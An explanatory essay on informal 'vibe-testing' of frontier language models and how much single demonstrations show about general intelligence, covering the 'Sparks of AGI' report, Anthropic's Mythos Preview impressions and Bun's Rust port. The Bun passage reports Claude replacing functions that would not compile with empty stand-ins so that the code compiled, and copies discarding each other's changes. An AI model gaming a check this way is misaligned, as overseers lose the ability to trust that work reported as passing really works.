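# Informal evaluation of frontier language models and what it can show about general intelligence

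## What informal evaluation is and why it is used

Informal evaluation is the practice of judging an AI model by trying prompts of one's own choosing, without a fixed set of tasks or a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, reviewers and software teams all do it, often in the first days after a company releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Many call it "vibe-testing" or a "vibe check". Some draw large conclusions from the answers, as a Microsoft team did in 2023 when it reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's GPT-4. AGI roughly means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's, but it has no agreed definition, which is a large part of why such conclusions are hard to judge.

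### Models, prompts and runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The user's text is the prompt, and one attempt by a model at one prompt is a run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models.

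Two runs of the same prompt often give different answers, mainly because the software is designed to draw each token at random according to the computed probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.2 is drawn about one time in five. Each token depends on the text before it, so one early difference can make the rest of the two answers diverge. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so one would expect identical answers.

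In practice, a model's outputs to identical requests still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to the changing load on the servers, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. The lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

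A single answer is only one of many a model could give to the same prompt, and the results can vary much more on long tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, that repeated attempts at one task can produce "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps.

### Exploring a model and testing a claim about it

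A demonstration is a single output, or a small selection of outputs, that someone shows as evidence of an ability. A qualitative report is a published account of a model based mainly on descriptions of demonstrations. Most of this material comes from exploration, in which the evaluator types a prompt, reads the answer and uses it to choose the next prompt, without anyone having defined in advance what would count as failure.

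Testing a hypothesis requires a different order of work from exploration. The evaluator first writes down a claim, for instance that the model can follow written directions through an unfamiliar map. The evaluator then writes the prompts, sets the scoring rule and decides which results would count against the claim, all before the first run. Exploration is a good way to find claims worth testing, but the answer that suggested a claim cannot also serve as an independent check on it, since the evaluator would never have framed the claim without that answer.

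Informal and structured evaluation can follow each other within one project. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes a data scientist working on law-enforcement tools who begins with manual prompting to learn what to look for in the answers. He then generates a larger set of answers, systematically varying the models, instructions and temperature, and collects them in a spreadsheet. The tool's users rate these answers.

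The result of an informal evaluation can depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn vibe-testing into a procedure, and defines it as evaluators adapting both what they test and the criteria by which they judge the answers. In an experiment with programming problems, language models rewrote benchmark items to suit imaginary users, then judged pairs of answers from each user's point of view. For an imaginary beginner, one model won 3% of its comparisons with a rival on the original items, 6% on items that were reworded but not personalised, and 77% on the personalised items. No real beginners took part, so the results are weak evidence of what beginners prefer, but they show that two careful evaluators with different purposes could test the same pair of models and reach opposite verdicts.

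### Why researchers probe informally

Researchers use informal evaluation, even though it depends so much on the person doing it, partly because benchmarks soon become too easy for new AI systems. In 2018, Samuel Bowman of New York University and colleagues assembled GLUE, a set of language comprehension tests. Eisenstein's 2023 *Nature* feature, *A test of artificial intelligence*, describes how AI systems soon exceeded human scores on GLUE, and how some quickly did the same on SuperGLUE, a harder version from the same team. The larger BIG-bench collection contained around 200 tests, and when it came out, Google's PaLM model could already beat humans on nearly two-thirds of them.

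Business Standard reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at building software exploits. Once a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark, that benchmark cannot show whether the next model is better.

High scores may also reflect training on the test items, since many good benchmarks are public. A prompt the evaluator has just written did not exist when the developers collected the training data, although a very similar one may have.

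Benchmarks suit tasks with a clear solution, such as an exam question, but some work has no single right answer. Van der Maden and colleagues describe how Google's NotebookLM team wanted to know whether podcasts with machine-written scripts were entertaining and found that yes-or-no ratings and numerical scales did not capture this. In their interviews, a researcher on in-car voice systems described sessions in which the model did something only loosely related to the request. The engineers took it for a bug, while the person trying the system was delighted and thought it had done what was wanted, so a scoring rule would have reflected only one of these judgments.

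Of the reasons for using informal evaluation, coverage bears most directly on claims about general intelligence. A new model may have abilities that nobody has written a test for, and someone has to notice an ability before anyone can measure it. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They also think AI systems likely have cognitive processes that humans lack, and a set of tests adapted from human psychology would not test for those.

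Users give similar reasons. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their own workflow and style. The volunteers were recruited through platforms such as X and Reddit, and 92% used AI tools daily, so they were enthusiasts rather than typical users. The mismatches they felt could mean that the benchmark missed something or that the user tried too few prompts. Vibe-testing is not only a matter of taste, since 92% of respondents named correctness among their criteria, compared with 59% for clarity.

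### How product teams use such checks

The fullest account of informal evaluation in practice comes from van der Maden and colleagues. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked in fields including healthcare, law, education and enterprise software, at employers ranging from firms of fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Most used other companies' models and did not train their own.

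Twelve of the 19 interviewees described starting with vibe checks, and one called these checks "irreplaceable". Only three could explain even fairly clearly what they did in a check, while others spoke of gut feeling. The clearest description came from a designer of a creative-writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, read the lines aloud, judged whether they sounded like a real person and recorded a score in a very large spreadsheet. She still said that the result rested on vibes. Another interviewee listed what he liked and disliked in the outputs and turned the list into explicit criteria.

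Formal benchmarks played a small part. Some teams looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on its product. One interviewee found such suites "bordering on useless" for his purpose. Eleven participants were trying to turn their improvised checks into something reusable, and most had not got as far as they wanted.

Seventeen of the 19 participants said they had evaluation results but did not know what to change, the problem that gives the study its title. A tester told one team that its chatbot sounded patronising. The team believed her but could not tell from her remark whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or the course of the conversation. Numerical scores did not solve the problem either. Another participant pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help to someone who does not know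 what caused it.

Earlier studies of the same kind treated heavy reliance on manual checking as a weakness that better metrics would fix. Van der Maden and colleagues instead see it as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose quality depends on context. Their argument is persuasive for product teams, who need to know whether a product works for particular people and can treat those people's impressions as direct evidence. It does not carry over to claims about general intelligence, which no particular user's satisfaction would settle. The study is also limited because the researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, recorded what people said they did without observing it, and held the interviews before any of the 2026 models came out.

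### Why "general intelligence" is hard to test

Anyone who wants to know whether a model has general intelligence must first choose among definitions that call for different tests, whereas a product team can at least ask its users what they need.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage,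 the ability to keep learning from new experience. The paper does not score the models of 2026.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, as summarised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). He rejects performance as the measure.

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that retains nothing between sessions, but works from long files of notes that other software gives it each time, might outperform people at most paid work and so satisfy the Charter. It would still get zero for long-term memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Conversely, a system with all the abilities of a well-educated adult would score 100% on their test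 but might not outperform specialists at most jobs, because the test excludes specialised professional know-how and physical skill. A model trained intensively on examples from every occupation could satisfy the Charter but be slow to pick up an unfamiliar game, which would count heavily against it on Chollet's view.

Aguilera Briones examined one such claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychological definition and Chollet's, and he could not reach a verdict under the economic one because there was no evidence about the replacement of human labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. It is harder to dispute that the definitions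 can lead to different verdicts, because the imagined cases above do not depend on his scores.

GPT-6 Astra has already prompted the same argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said soon after the launch announcement that people may later see Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, though the launch materials do not formally claim this. Business Standard compared the model with the Charter and judged that it goes further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. The newspaper also reported a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. This is evidence about the Charter's definition, but it shows little about whether Astra stores memories as an adult does or how quickly it learns.

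Even a precise-looking definition such as "better than humans" leaves open which humans to compare the system with, and the proposals differ on this too. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the system.

In 1950, Alan Turing tried to get round the problem of defining intelligence by proposing to judge machines by conversation, in what he called the imitation game. A human judge talks with a person and a machine pretending to be a person, and has to work out which is the machine.

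Nobody has found a substitute that everyone accepts. Before testing a model for general intelligence, the evaluator therefore has to write down which definition the claim relies on, which people the model must match and at which tasks, and what tools and how much time each side gets.

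## Why authors of qualitative reports warn that their method is subjective

The Microsoft team that reported "sparks" of AGI in 2023 had no agreed definition of intelligence to work from. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that people recognise intelligence when they see it but find it very hard to define. Without a definition, an evaluator relies on personal judgment at almost every step, as the team acknowledged in the introduction to its report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview gives a similar warning about its collection of staff impressions. Microsoft and Anthropic used much the same method but made very different claims.

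### The 2023 report on GPT-4

Microsoft researchers started experimenting with GPT-4 in 2022, months before OpenAI announced it. In March 2023 they published a 155-page report, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which concluded that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI" (quoted in Axios, *Where AI evolves from here*, 2023). They pointed to its ability to solve new and difficult tasks in fields including mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology.

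The tasks were very varied. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a May 2023 New York Times story, describes several. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top, and the ingenuity of this startled the team. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a program to assess a person's risk of diabetes, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. Eisenstein mentions dozens of challenges, including navigating a virtual map from written instructions.

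In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. He told Microsoft Research that the earlier puzzles and poems had always left him wondering whether the answer was somewhere on the internet. The idea of a unicorn came from his three-year-old daughter, who loved them. GPT-4's picture was imperfect and quite abstract, but it had the parts that make up a unicorn. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, since it would be an odd thing to draw in a language meant for mathematical documents, and he said that further experiments confirmed this. Even if he was right, GPT-4 could have learned from drawings of horses, or from unicorns in other kinds of code.

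The team then tried a harder version. They heavily altered the code for a unicorn, removing the horn, and asked GPT-4 to revise it so that it drew a whole unicorn again, which GPT-4 did. Bubeck called the result "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. He argued to Eisenstein that GPT-4 must have identified the head and worked out where a horn belongs on it, and that this requires some concept of the animal's anatomy.

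The repair is better evidence than the original drawing because the altered code was new, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have had a finished answer to copy. But it does not rule out the sceptics' explanation that a model trained on much of the internet can form enough associations between pieces of text to produce such results without understanding them. "Undeniable" is a strong word for the conclusion, since other researchers disputed it.

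### Bubeck's defence of the method, and the failures he listed

Bubeck had better reasons for not relying on benchmarks than critics sometimes allowed. He found them too easy, and he told Microsoft Research that his team did not know exactly what data GPT-4 had been trained on. GPT-4 could reproduce a code that Google's researchers had hidden in the BIG-bench collection to check whether a model had been trained on the tests.

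Human exams had a different weakness. GPT-4 did better than every human user on a website's mock interview for software engineers at Amazon, but Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow because they assume the candidate will, but GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions. Finally, he saw no good way to score open-ended work. If a benchmark asks for a positive film review and the model writes one quite unlike the human example, the model's review could be better or worse than the example.

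These are good reasons to look beyond the benchmarks of 2023, but they do not make Bubeck's alternative reliable. His method was to ask the model creative and difficult questions whose answers are not online, and to discuss its answers with it. The evaluator therefore has to decide which questions are creative and difficult, and whether the discussion went well.

He was open about GPT-4's failures. It failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle, and although it could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems, it sometimes made elementary mistakes when adding two numbers. When the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it answered gate C2, but the correct answer was B3.

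Bubeck's favourite illustration was a short sum, such as three times seven plus 21 times 27, in which GPT-4 had to change one digit so that the result changed in a specified way. A person would try one digit after another before answering. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, got it wrong and then made more mistakes in justifying it. Bubeck attributed this to the model generating one word at a time without a plan, so that each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from.

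Bubeck accepted his interviewer's description of GPT-4 as "lowercase" AGI because it lacked memory and could not easily learn new concepts. He said it would qualify as AGI in capital letters if it had both abilities. He also rejected the idea that a generally intelligent system must cope with every environment or find the best solution, since people do neither. He thought a system that can discuss and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people already has general intelligence of a kind. Much of the disagreement over the report comes from this definition rather than from GPT-4's behavior.

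### What the critics objected to

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible. It was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. The team had used an early version, which OpenAI had not yet adjusted to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. An outsider who tried the unicorn prompt and got a poor drawing would therefore have learned little about the report, because the difference in versions could explain the failure. Later versions of GPT-4 made comparison harder still, since some researchers found that they performed considerably differently from the versions described in published papers.

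The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to secrecy about the model. In a post that Communications of the ACM republished, he called the report a press release "masquerading as science". OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, so he thought nobody could seriously test the claim of general intelligence. He compared the authors to a crank who announces a great idea, refuses to explain how it works and shows only the output.

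Because nobody outside OpenAI knew the training data, Bubeck concluded that he should write new prompts, while Marcus concluded that nobody should believe the results. Marcus is right that a new prompt may closely resemble text in the training data, and that an outsider cannot find out how closely. But he goes too far in ruling out any serious test, because outsiders can learn a good deal by changing a prompt and seeing how the answers change. They need access to the same model to do this, so Mitchell's objection is more damaging than Marcus's. Marcus also passed on a warning from his colleague Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, in which case a prompt might no longer be new once someone had tried it.

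Marcus objected to the description of GPT-4 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system, and asked whether a calculator might qualify as one too. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4 could do far more than a calculator, but the paper did not specify what a system would have to fail at for the description to be false.

Other critics objected to the conclusions drawn from the observations. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, said that the report showed some interesting phenomena but made "some really over-the-top claims", according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer worried that people who hear that a system is highly intelligent may trust it even when it is deeply flawed. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that GPT-4's text came from anything like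 human reasoning, and pointed out that everyone anthropomorphises complicated machines, including the people who work on them.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were turning the research paper into a format for publicity. As evidence he used the caveat in "Sparks of AGI" that its approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of research at Microsoft, answered that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour. They chose the title in the hope of exciting other scientists' interest. That is a legitimate aim for a call to further research, but it has nothing to do with how well the evidence supports the title.

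### Anthropic's impressions of Claude Mythos Preview

A system card describes an AI model and the tests its developer ran on it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. For the first time, the card included a section called "Impressions", about 20 pages long.

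Anthropic explains in the Mythos Preview card that the public usually gets to know a model by talking to it and sharing notable outputs. Few people would be able to do that with Mythos Preview, so the card would make up an unusually large part of what anyone knew about it. Anthropic included a section of qualitative observations as an experiment in filling that gap. It asks readers to treat the observations as "illustrative", not as evidence for or against the card's formal evaluations. It adds that even confident claims in the section reflect a particular person talking to the model in a particular context, and might not hold in another setting.

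Staff who used the chat interface found the model's advice as good as a trusted friend's, and noticed that it tended to end conversations earlier than they expected. Engineers described giving it tasks that took many hours and coming back later, which some had never been able to do before. Those who worked with it step by step saw less benefit, and some found it too slow. Reliability engineers, who keep live systems running, reported that it often mistook correlation for causation and that they could not leave it to repair a production system unsupervised.

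Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to staff discussions about it on Slack and asked it to describe its own patterns of behaviour. Different instances of the model gave consistent descriptions. Their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent observers would, because every instance was the same model reading discussions by the same staff. Anthropic also cautions that the model tends to produce overly neat stories.

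Other parts of the section are closer to an experiment. Anthropic gave four models the text of Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants them to have, and asked whether they endorsed it, collecting 25 answers per condition. Mythos Preview endorsed it in the opening sentence all 25 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers. Anthropic also connected each model to a second copy of itself for 30 turns and repeated this 200 times. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55% ended with the two copies talking in circles about being unable to end the conversation. Unlike a single transcript, these counts show how often a behaviour occurred under one set of conditions.

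Some comparisons between models rest on uneven evidence. When a user sent only the word "hi" over and over, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave irritated replies, said it would stop answering, and then did. Mythos Preview often responded with long serial stories that had a recurring cast. But Anthropic says the Sonnet 3.5 result came from anecdotal, one-off testing, and Mythos Preview was the first model whose responses it studied at scale. One conversation with Sonnet 3.5 can't show that the two models differ in character, because another run might have gone differently.

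The most informal material in the card includes puns, short stories and what Anthropic calls some of its "favorite quotes" from a Slack bot that ran on Mythos Preview. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quote from this part of the card because it had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The mistake may have been purely clerical, but somebody had chosen the quote to show what Mythos Preview was like, and its style had not revealed the mistake before publication.

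Anthropic left the section out of its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its July *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, and its September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The June and July cards still include short items on informal reports, within the assessment of whether the model behaves as intended. The change fits the original reason for the section, because each of these cards covers a model that the public could use and form their own impressions of.

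### Where judgment enters

Both sets of authors had grounds for a warning, and the grounds differ enough that curing one would leave the others in place.

In a qualitative report, the author picks the prompts. Bubeck chose a unicorn because his daughter liked unicorns, and TikZ because he used it at work. An evaluator with other habits could collect quite different evidence about the same model, as the AI researcher Konstantine Arkoudas did in August 2023. He tested GPT-4 on 21 challenges of his own and concluded from its poor performance that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning", as Eisenstein reports. Neither man drew his problems from a defined range of tasks, so there is no way to tell which collection represents GPT-4 better.

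The same person usually judges the answers as well. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 had drawn the unicorn "so beautifully", while Eisenstein thought the drawing only loosely resembled the animal and would not win any prizes. Bubeck also ranked GPT-4's prose with that of some of the best authors, although he admitted that he had a novice's eye for it. People are also quick to see a mind behind fluent text, which is called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chat program. According to the Mythos Preview card, some staff called the model's curt instructions to copies of itself working on parts of a task "disrespectful", but Anthropic suggests that short commands may just be an efficient way to communicate with the copies.

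The choice of which excerpts to print is also subjective. Anthropic says it chose excerpts because they were striking, revealing or amusing, so a typical dull answer had little chance of appearing. Readers therefore cannot tell from the excerpts how often the model behaves in a particular way. Counting all 200 conversations removes most of Anthropic's discretion over what to include, although it still wrote the opening instructions and decided how to classify the topics.

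Authors may also gain from a favourable result. When Microsoft's researchers praised GPT-4, the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. It later set up several research groups to explore the ideas in the report, one of them led by Bubeck. Anthropic was describing its own product. An interested author makes many small decisions about prompts, answers and excerpts, and a slight preference in each could add up without any intent to mislead. These interests do not show that any observation is false, and both companies published failures that an advertisement would have left out.

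Finally, outsiders may be unable to check a qualitative report. The early version of GPT-4 was never available to the public. Anthropic wrote its qualitative section on Mythos Preview because so few people could try the model, which also meant that hardly anyone could confirm what the section said. The partners who received the model had to use it for cybersecurity, so even they were poorly placed to find out whether it gave advice like a trusted friend.

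### Whether a caveat offsets a bold title

The caveat in the GPT-4 report reached fewer people than the title. Axios opened with the step towards AGI and added that, according to the report, GPT-4 had climbed several rungs higher than anyone thought. The New York Times mentioned the caveat only in Sap's criticism. This is predictable, since far more people see a title than read the introduction to a 155-page report, and authors can consider this when choosing a title.

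The words "sparks" and "early experiments" in the paper's title do hedge its claim. But a warning that a method may fall short of scientific standards should also weaken the conclusions, and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" still concluded that GPT-4 had attained a form of general intelligence. The warning did little to restrain Bubeck, who later spoke of undeniable evidence. The distinction between lowercase and uppercase AGI would have been more informative, but it came up in a podcast rather than in the paper.

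Anthropic did better with its title, since a reader of a section called "Impressions" will expect only impressions. But the card states without qualification that the model is intuitive and empathetic, and that it reviews code more like a senior engineer. A reader who turns straight to those pages will not see the warning at the front of the section. The warning is also too broad, because it applies equally to a joke from Slack and a count of 200 conversations, although the count is real evidence about how the model behaves in that set-up.

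A caveat is most useful when it is part of the claim it qualifies. Bubeck nearly did this when he told the New York Times that GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it would be unable to do. An informal evaluation can support this because the statement is about his own expectations, which he was in a position to know.

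## What one success or one failure can establish

An evaluator who has seen one impressive answer may want to claim much more than that it exceeded expectations. Five possible claims, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

1. The model produced this output once.
2. It produces such an output reliably.
3. It still does so when the task varies.
4. It has the underlying ability.
5. It has general intelligence.

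### From a single output to general intelligence

Suppose a model correctly follows written directions through a map that the evaluator has just invented. To show that this happened once, the evaluator needs a complete record of the prompt, the answer, the model version, the settings and tools, and any help a person gave. Nobody can tell from this record how often the model would succeed, because even a model that succeeds in one run out of five will eventually produce a flawless transcript.

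To show that a model is reliable, an evaluator has to run the same prompt repeatedly and count the successes. The success rate needed depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that if a model does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%, she is not sure she would call that knowing or understanding. Even a model that succeeds in every run may depend on something peculiar to the prompt. If its training data included a nearly identical map, it could repeat the memorized route every time and fail on any other map.

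The evaluator therefore has to change the map, the length of the route and the wording. This is necessary even with newer models. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, test scores can still vary significantly with the wording, the available tools and the method of evaluation.

A model that succeeds across many variations may still be using a shortcut that works on all of them. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a once popular test of reasoning, a machine reads that Paul tried to call George on the phone but "he wasn't available", and has to work out who "he" is. Machines matched human scores on such questions in less than a decade. But Mitchell pointed out to Eisenstein that a machine can pick up statistical associations in language that are too subtle for people to notice, and so reach the right answer without understanding the sentence.

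To claim that a model has an ability, the evaluator has to think of the plausible shortcuts and show that the model succeeds without them. For instance, if the destination was always the last place named in the directions, the model could have answered without following the route, so the evaluator needs maps on which the last place named is the wrong answer.

Following directions is only one ability, and a claim of general intelligence needs tests of many different abilities, a stated definition and a comparison with people. Even a thousand more maps would not show whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game or remember last week's conversation.

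### How much one success should change a belief

A single success is still some evidence of an ability. Its weight depends on how much more probable the output would be from a model with the ability than from one without it. This is the likelihood ratio:

P(output if able) / P(output if not able)

To use the likelihood ratio, the evaluator first turns the initial belief into odds, the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it does not. The evaluator then multiplies these odds by the ratio to get the odds after seeing the output.

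In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model with the ability would answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model without it would still be right 50% of the time, by guessing or from memory. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a correct answer raises the odds to 0.45, a probability of about 31%. If a model without the ability would be right only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the same answer raises the probability to about 82%.

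How much one success establishes depends on the chance that a model without the ability would succeed anyway, and people usually disagree about that chance. Bubeck and the sceptics disagreed about it in the case of the unicorn's missing horn, but neither side had measured it. An evaluator who cannot defend a low estimate of that chance should not be much swayed by the output, however striking it looks.

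Repeating a prompt may also add less evidence than one would expect. Two independent successes on different prompts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise the evaluator's belief from 20% to about 45%. But if the model has memorised the answer to a prompt, it will probably succeed again on a second run, so the second success is good evidence of reliability but almost no further evidence of ability.

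### A very large success: the port of Bun

Evaluators also have to interpret successes much larger than a puzzle or a drawing. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run, test and package JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and discloses this at the top of his account.

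The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside developers. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but no one tested this estimate.

Claude needed a lot of supervision. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and tried the procedure on three files before extending it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies disrupted each other's work by using commands that set aside or discarded changes. When he asked for code that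 would compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not, and he had to change the reviewing copies' instructions.

The port was tested mainly with Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks on each of the three operating systems for which Sumner gives figures. He reports that the Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted. The port still introduced 19 known bugs in things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude put an operation inside a type of Rust check that the compiler leaves out of the released version of a program, so the operation was left out too.

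The account is strong evidence that this happened once. Sumner cites individual changes to the code, and other people can run the result. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of the tool and found Bun 1.4.0, although the latest public release was 1.3.14. This supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping an unreleased version, but it cannot show how much Sumner intervened. Readers have to rely on Sumner for that, and he works for the model's developer.

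The evidence for reliability is weaker, since Sumner described only one port. Its 1,448 files provide some repetition, but each went through review and correction, so the finished code does not show how often Claude's first attempt was right. Sumner also did not report trying the same procedure with a weaker model, so it is hard to separate what the new model contributed from what the procedure, the tests and Sumner himself contributed.

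Claude's port of Bun to Rust is stronger evidence of ability than most single demonstrations. Claude probably had no finished Rust version of Bun to remember, and guessing does not produce half a million lines of working code. The port is therefore strong evidence that Claude can translate a large program under close supervision, with a thorough test suite to correct it. It is much weaker evidence that Claude could have designed Bun, since the port deliberately kept the existing design, or that Claude could have managed without the tests.

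Even a task this large shows little about general intelligence. OpenAI's Charter has the definition closest to this kind of work, but Sumner describes one engineer and many copies of a model doing one job, which falls well short of that definition.

### What a failure rules out

A failure also has a likelihood ratio. The same invented evaluator starts with a 20% belief that the model has the ability and uses a prompt so awkward that a model with the ability fails half the time. A model without it fails 95% of the time, so a failure lowers the belief only to about 12%. The failure refutes the claim that the model always succeeds on this prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

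Models can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Davis (2025) reports in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* that in June 2025 OpenAI's o3 model misread one of his geometry problems as something trivial. When he clarified the slightly ambiguous wording, o3 found the right answer. An evaluator who had stopped at the first attempt would have attributed the failure to o3's geometry rather than to the wording of the question.

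### The lists of Marcus and Davis

Marcus and Davis had been collecting failures for years when they tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports the results of 157 tests. They used about 80 different prompts and ran almost all of them at two settings. Most prompts began a short story for GPT-3 to continue. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

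GPT-3 often passed a prompt at one setting and failed it at the other. One prompt described an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo when the child was born. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Barcelona, but at the more random setting it wrote Tokyo. Someone who saw only one of these answers might conclude that GPT-3 had learned that babies are born where their mothers are, or that it had not, depending on which answer they saw.

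Marcus and Davis acknowledged that they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had left out those that got reasonable answers from *AI Dungeon*, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress. The title of their *MIT Technology Review* article was less cautious, claiming that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about", which is hard to reconcile with 71 successes on prompts chosen to make it fail.

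The blogger Scott Alexander predicted that the silly errors of the image generator DALL-E would mostly disappear within months. A reader objected that the errors came from the lack of an internal model of the world. In June 2022 Alexander argued in *My Bet* that larger models would fix such mistakes. He tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 on the then-current version, which got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer.

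Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that testing only old failures let Alexander detect improvement but not deterioration. When answers vary between runs, some old failures will also become successes by chance, even if the model hasn't changed. Davis and Marcus therefore ran 80 prompts, nearly the whole list, through the newer version. It succeeded on 50% and failed on 40%, compared with 45% and 45% in 2020. It also got worse on some prompts. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven are left, but the newer version answered five.

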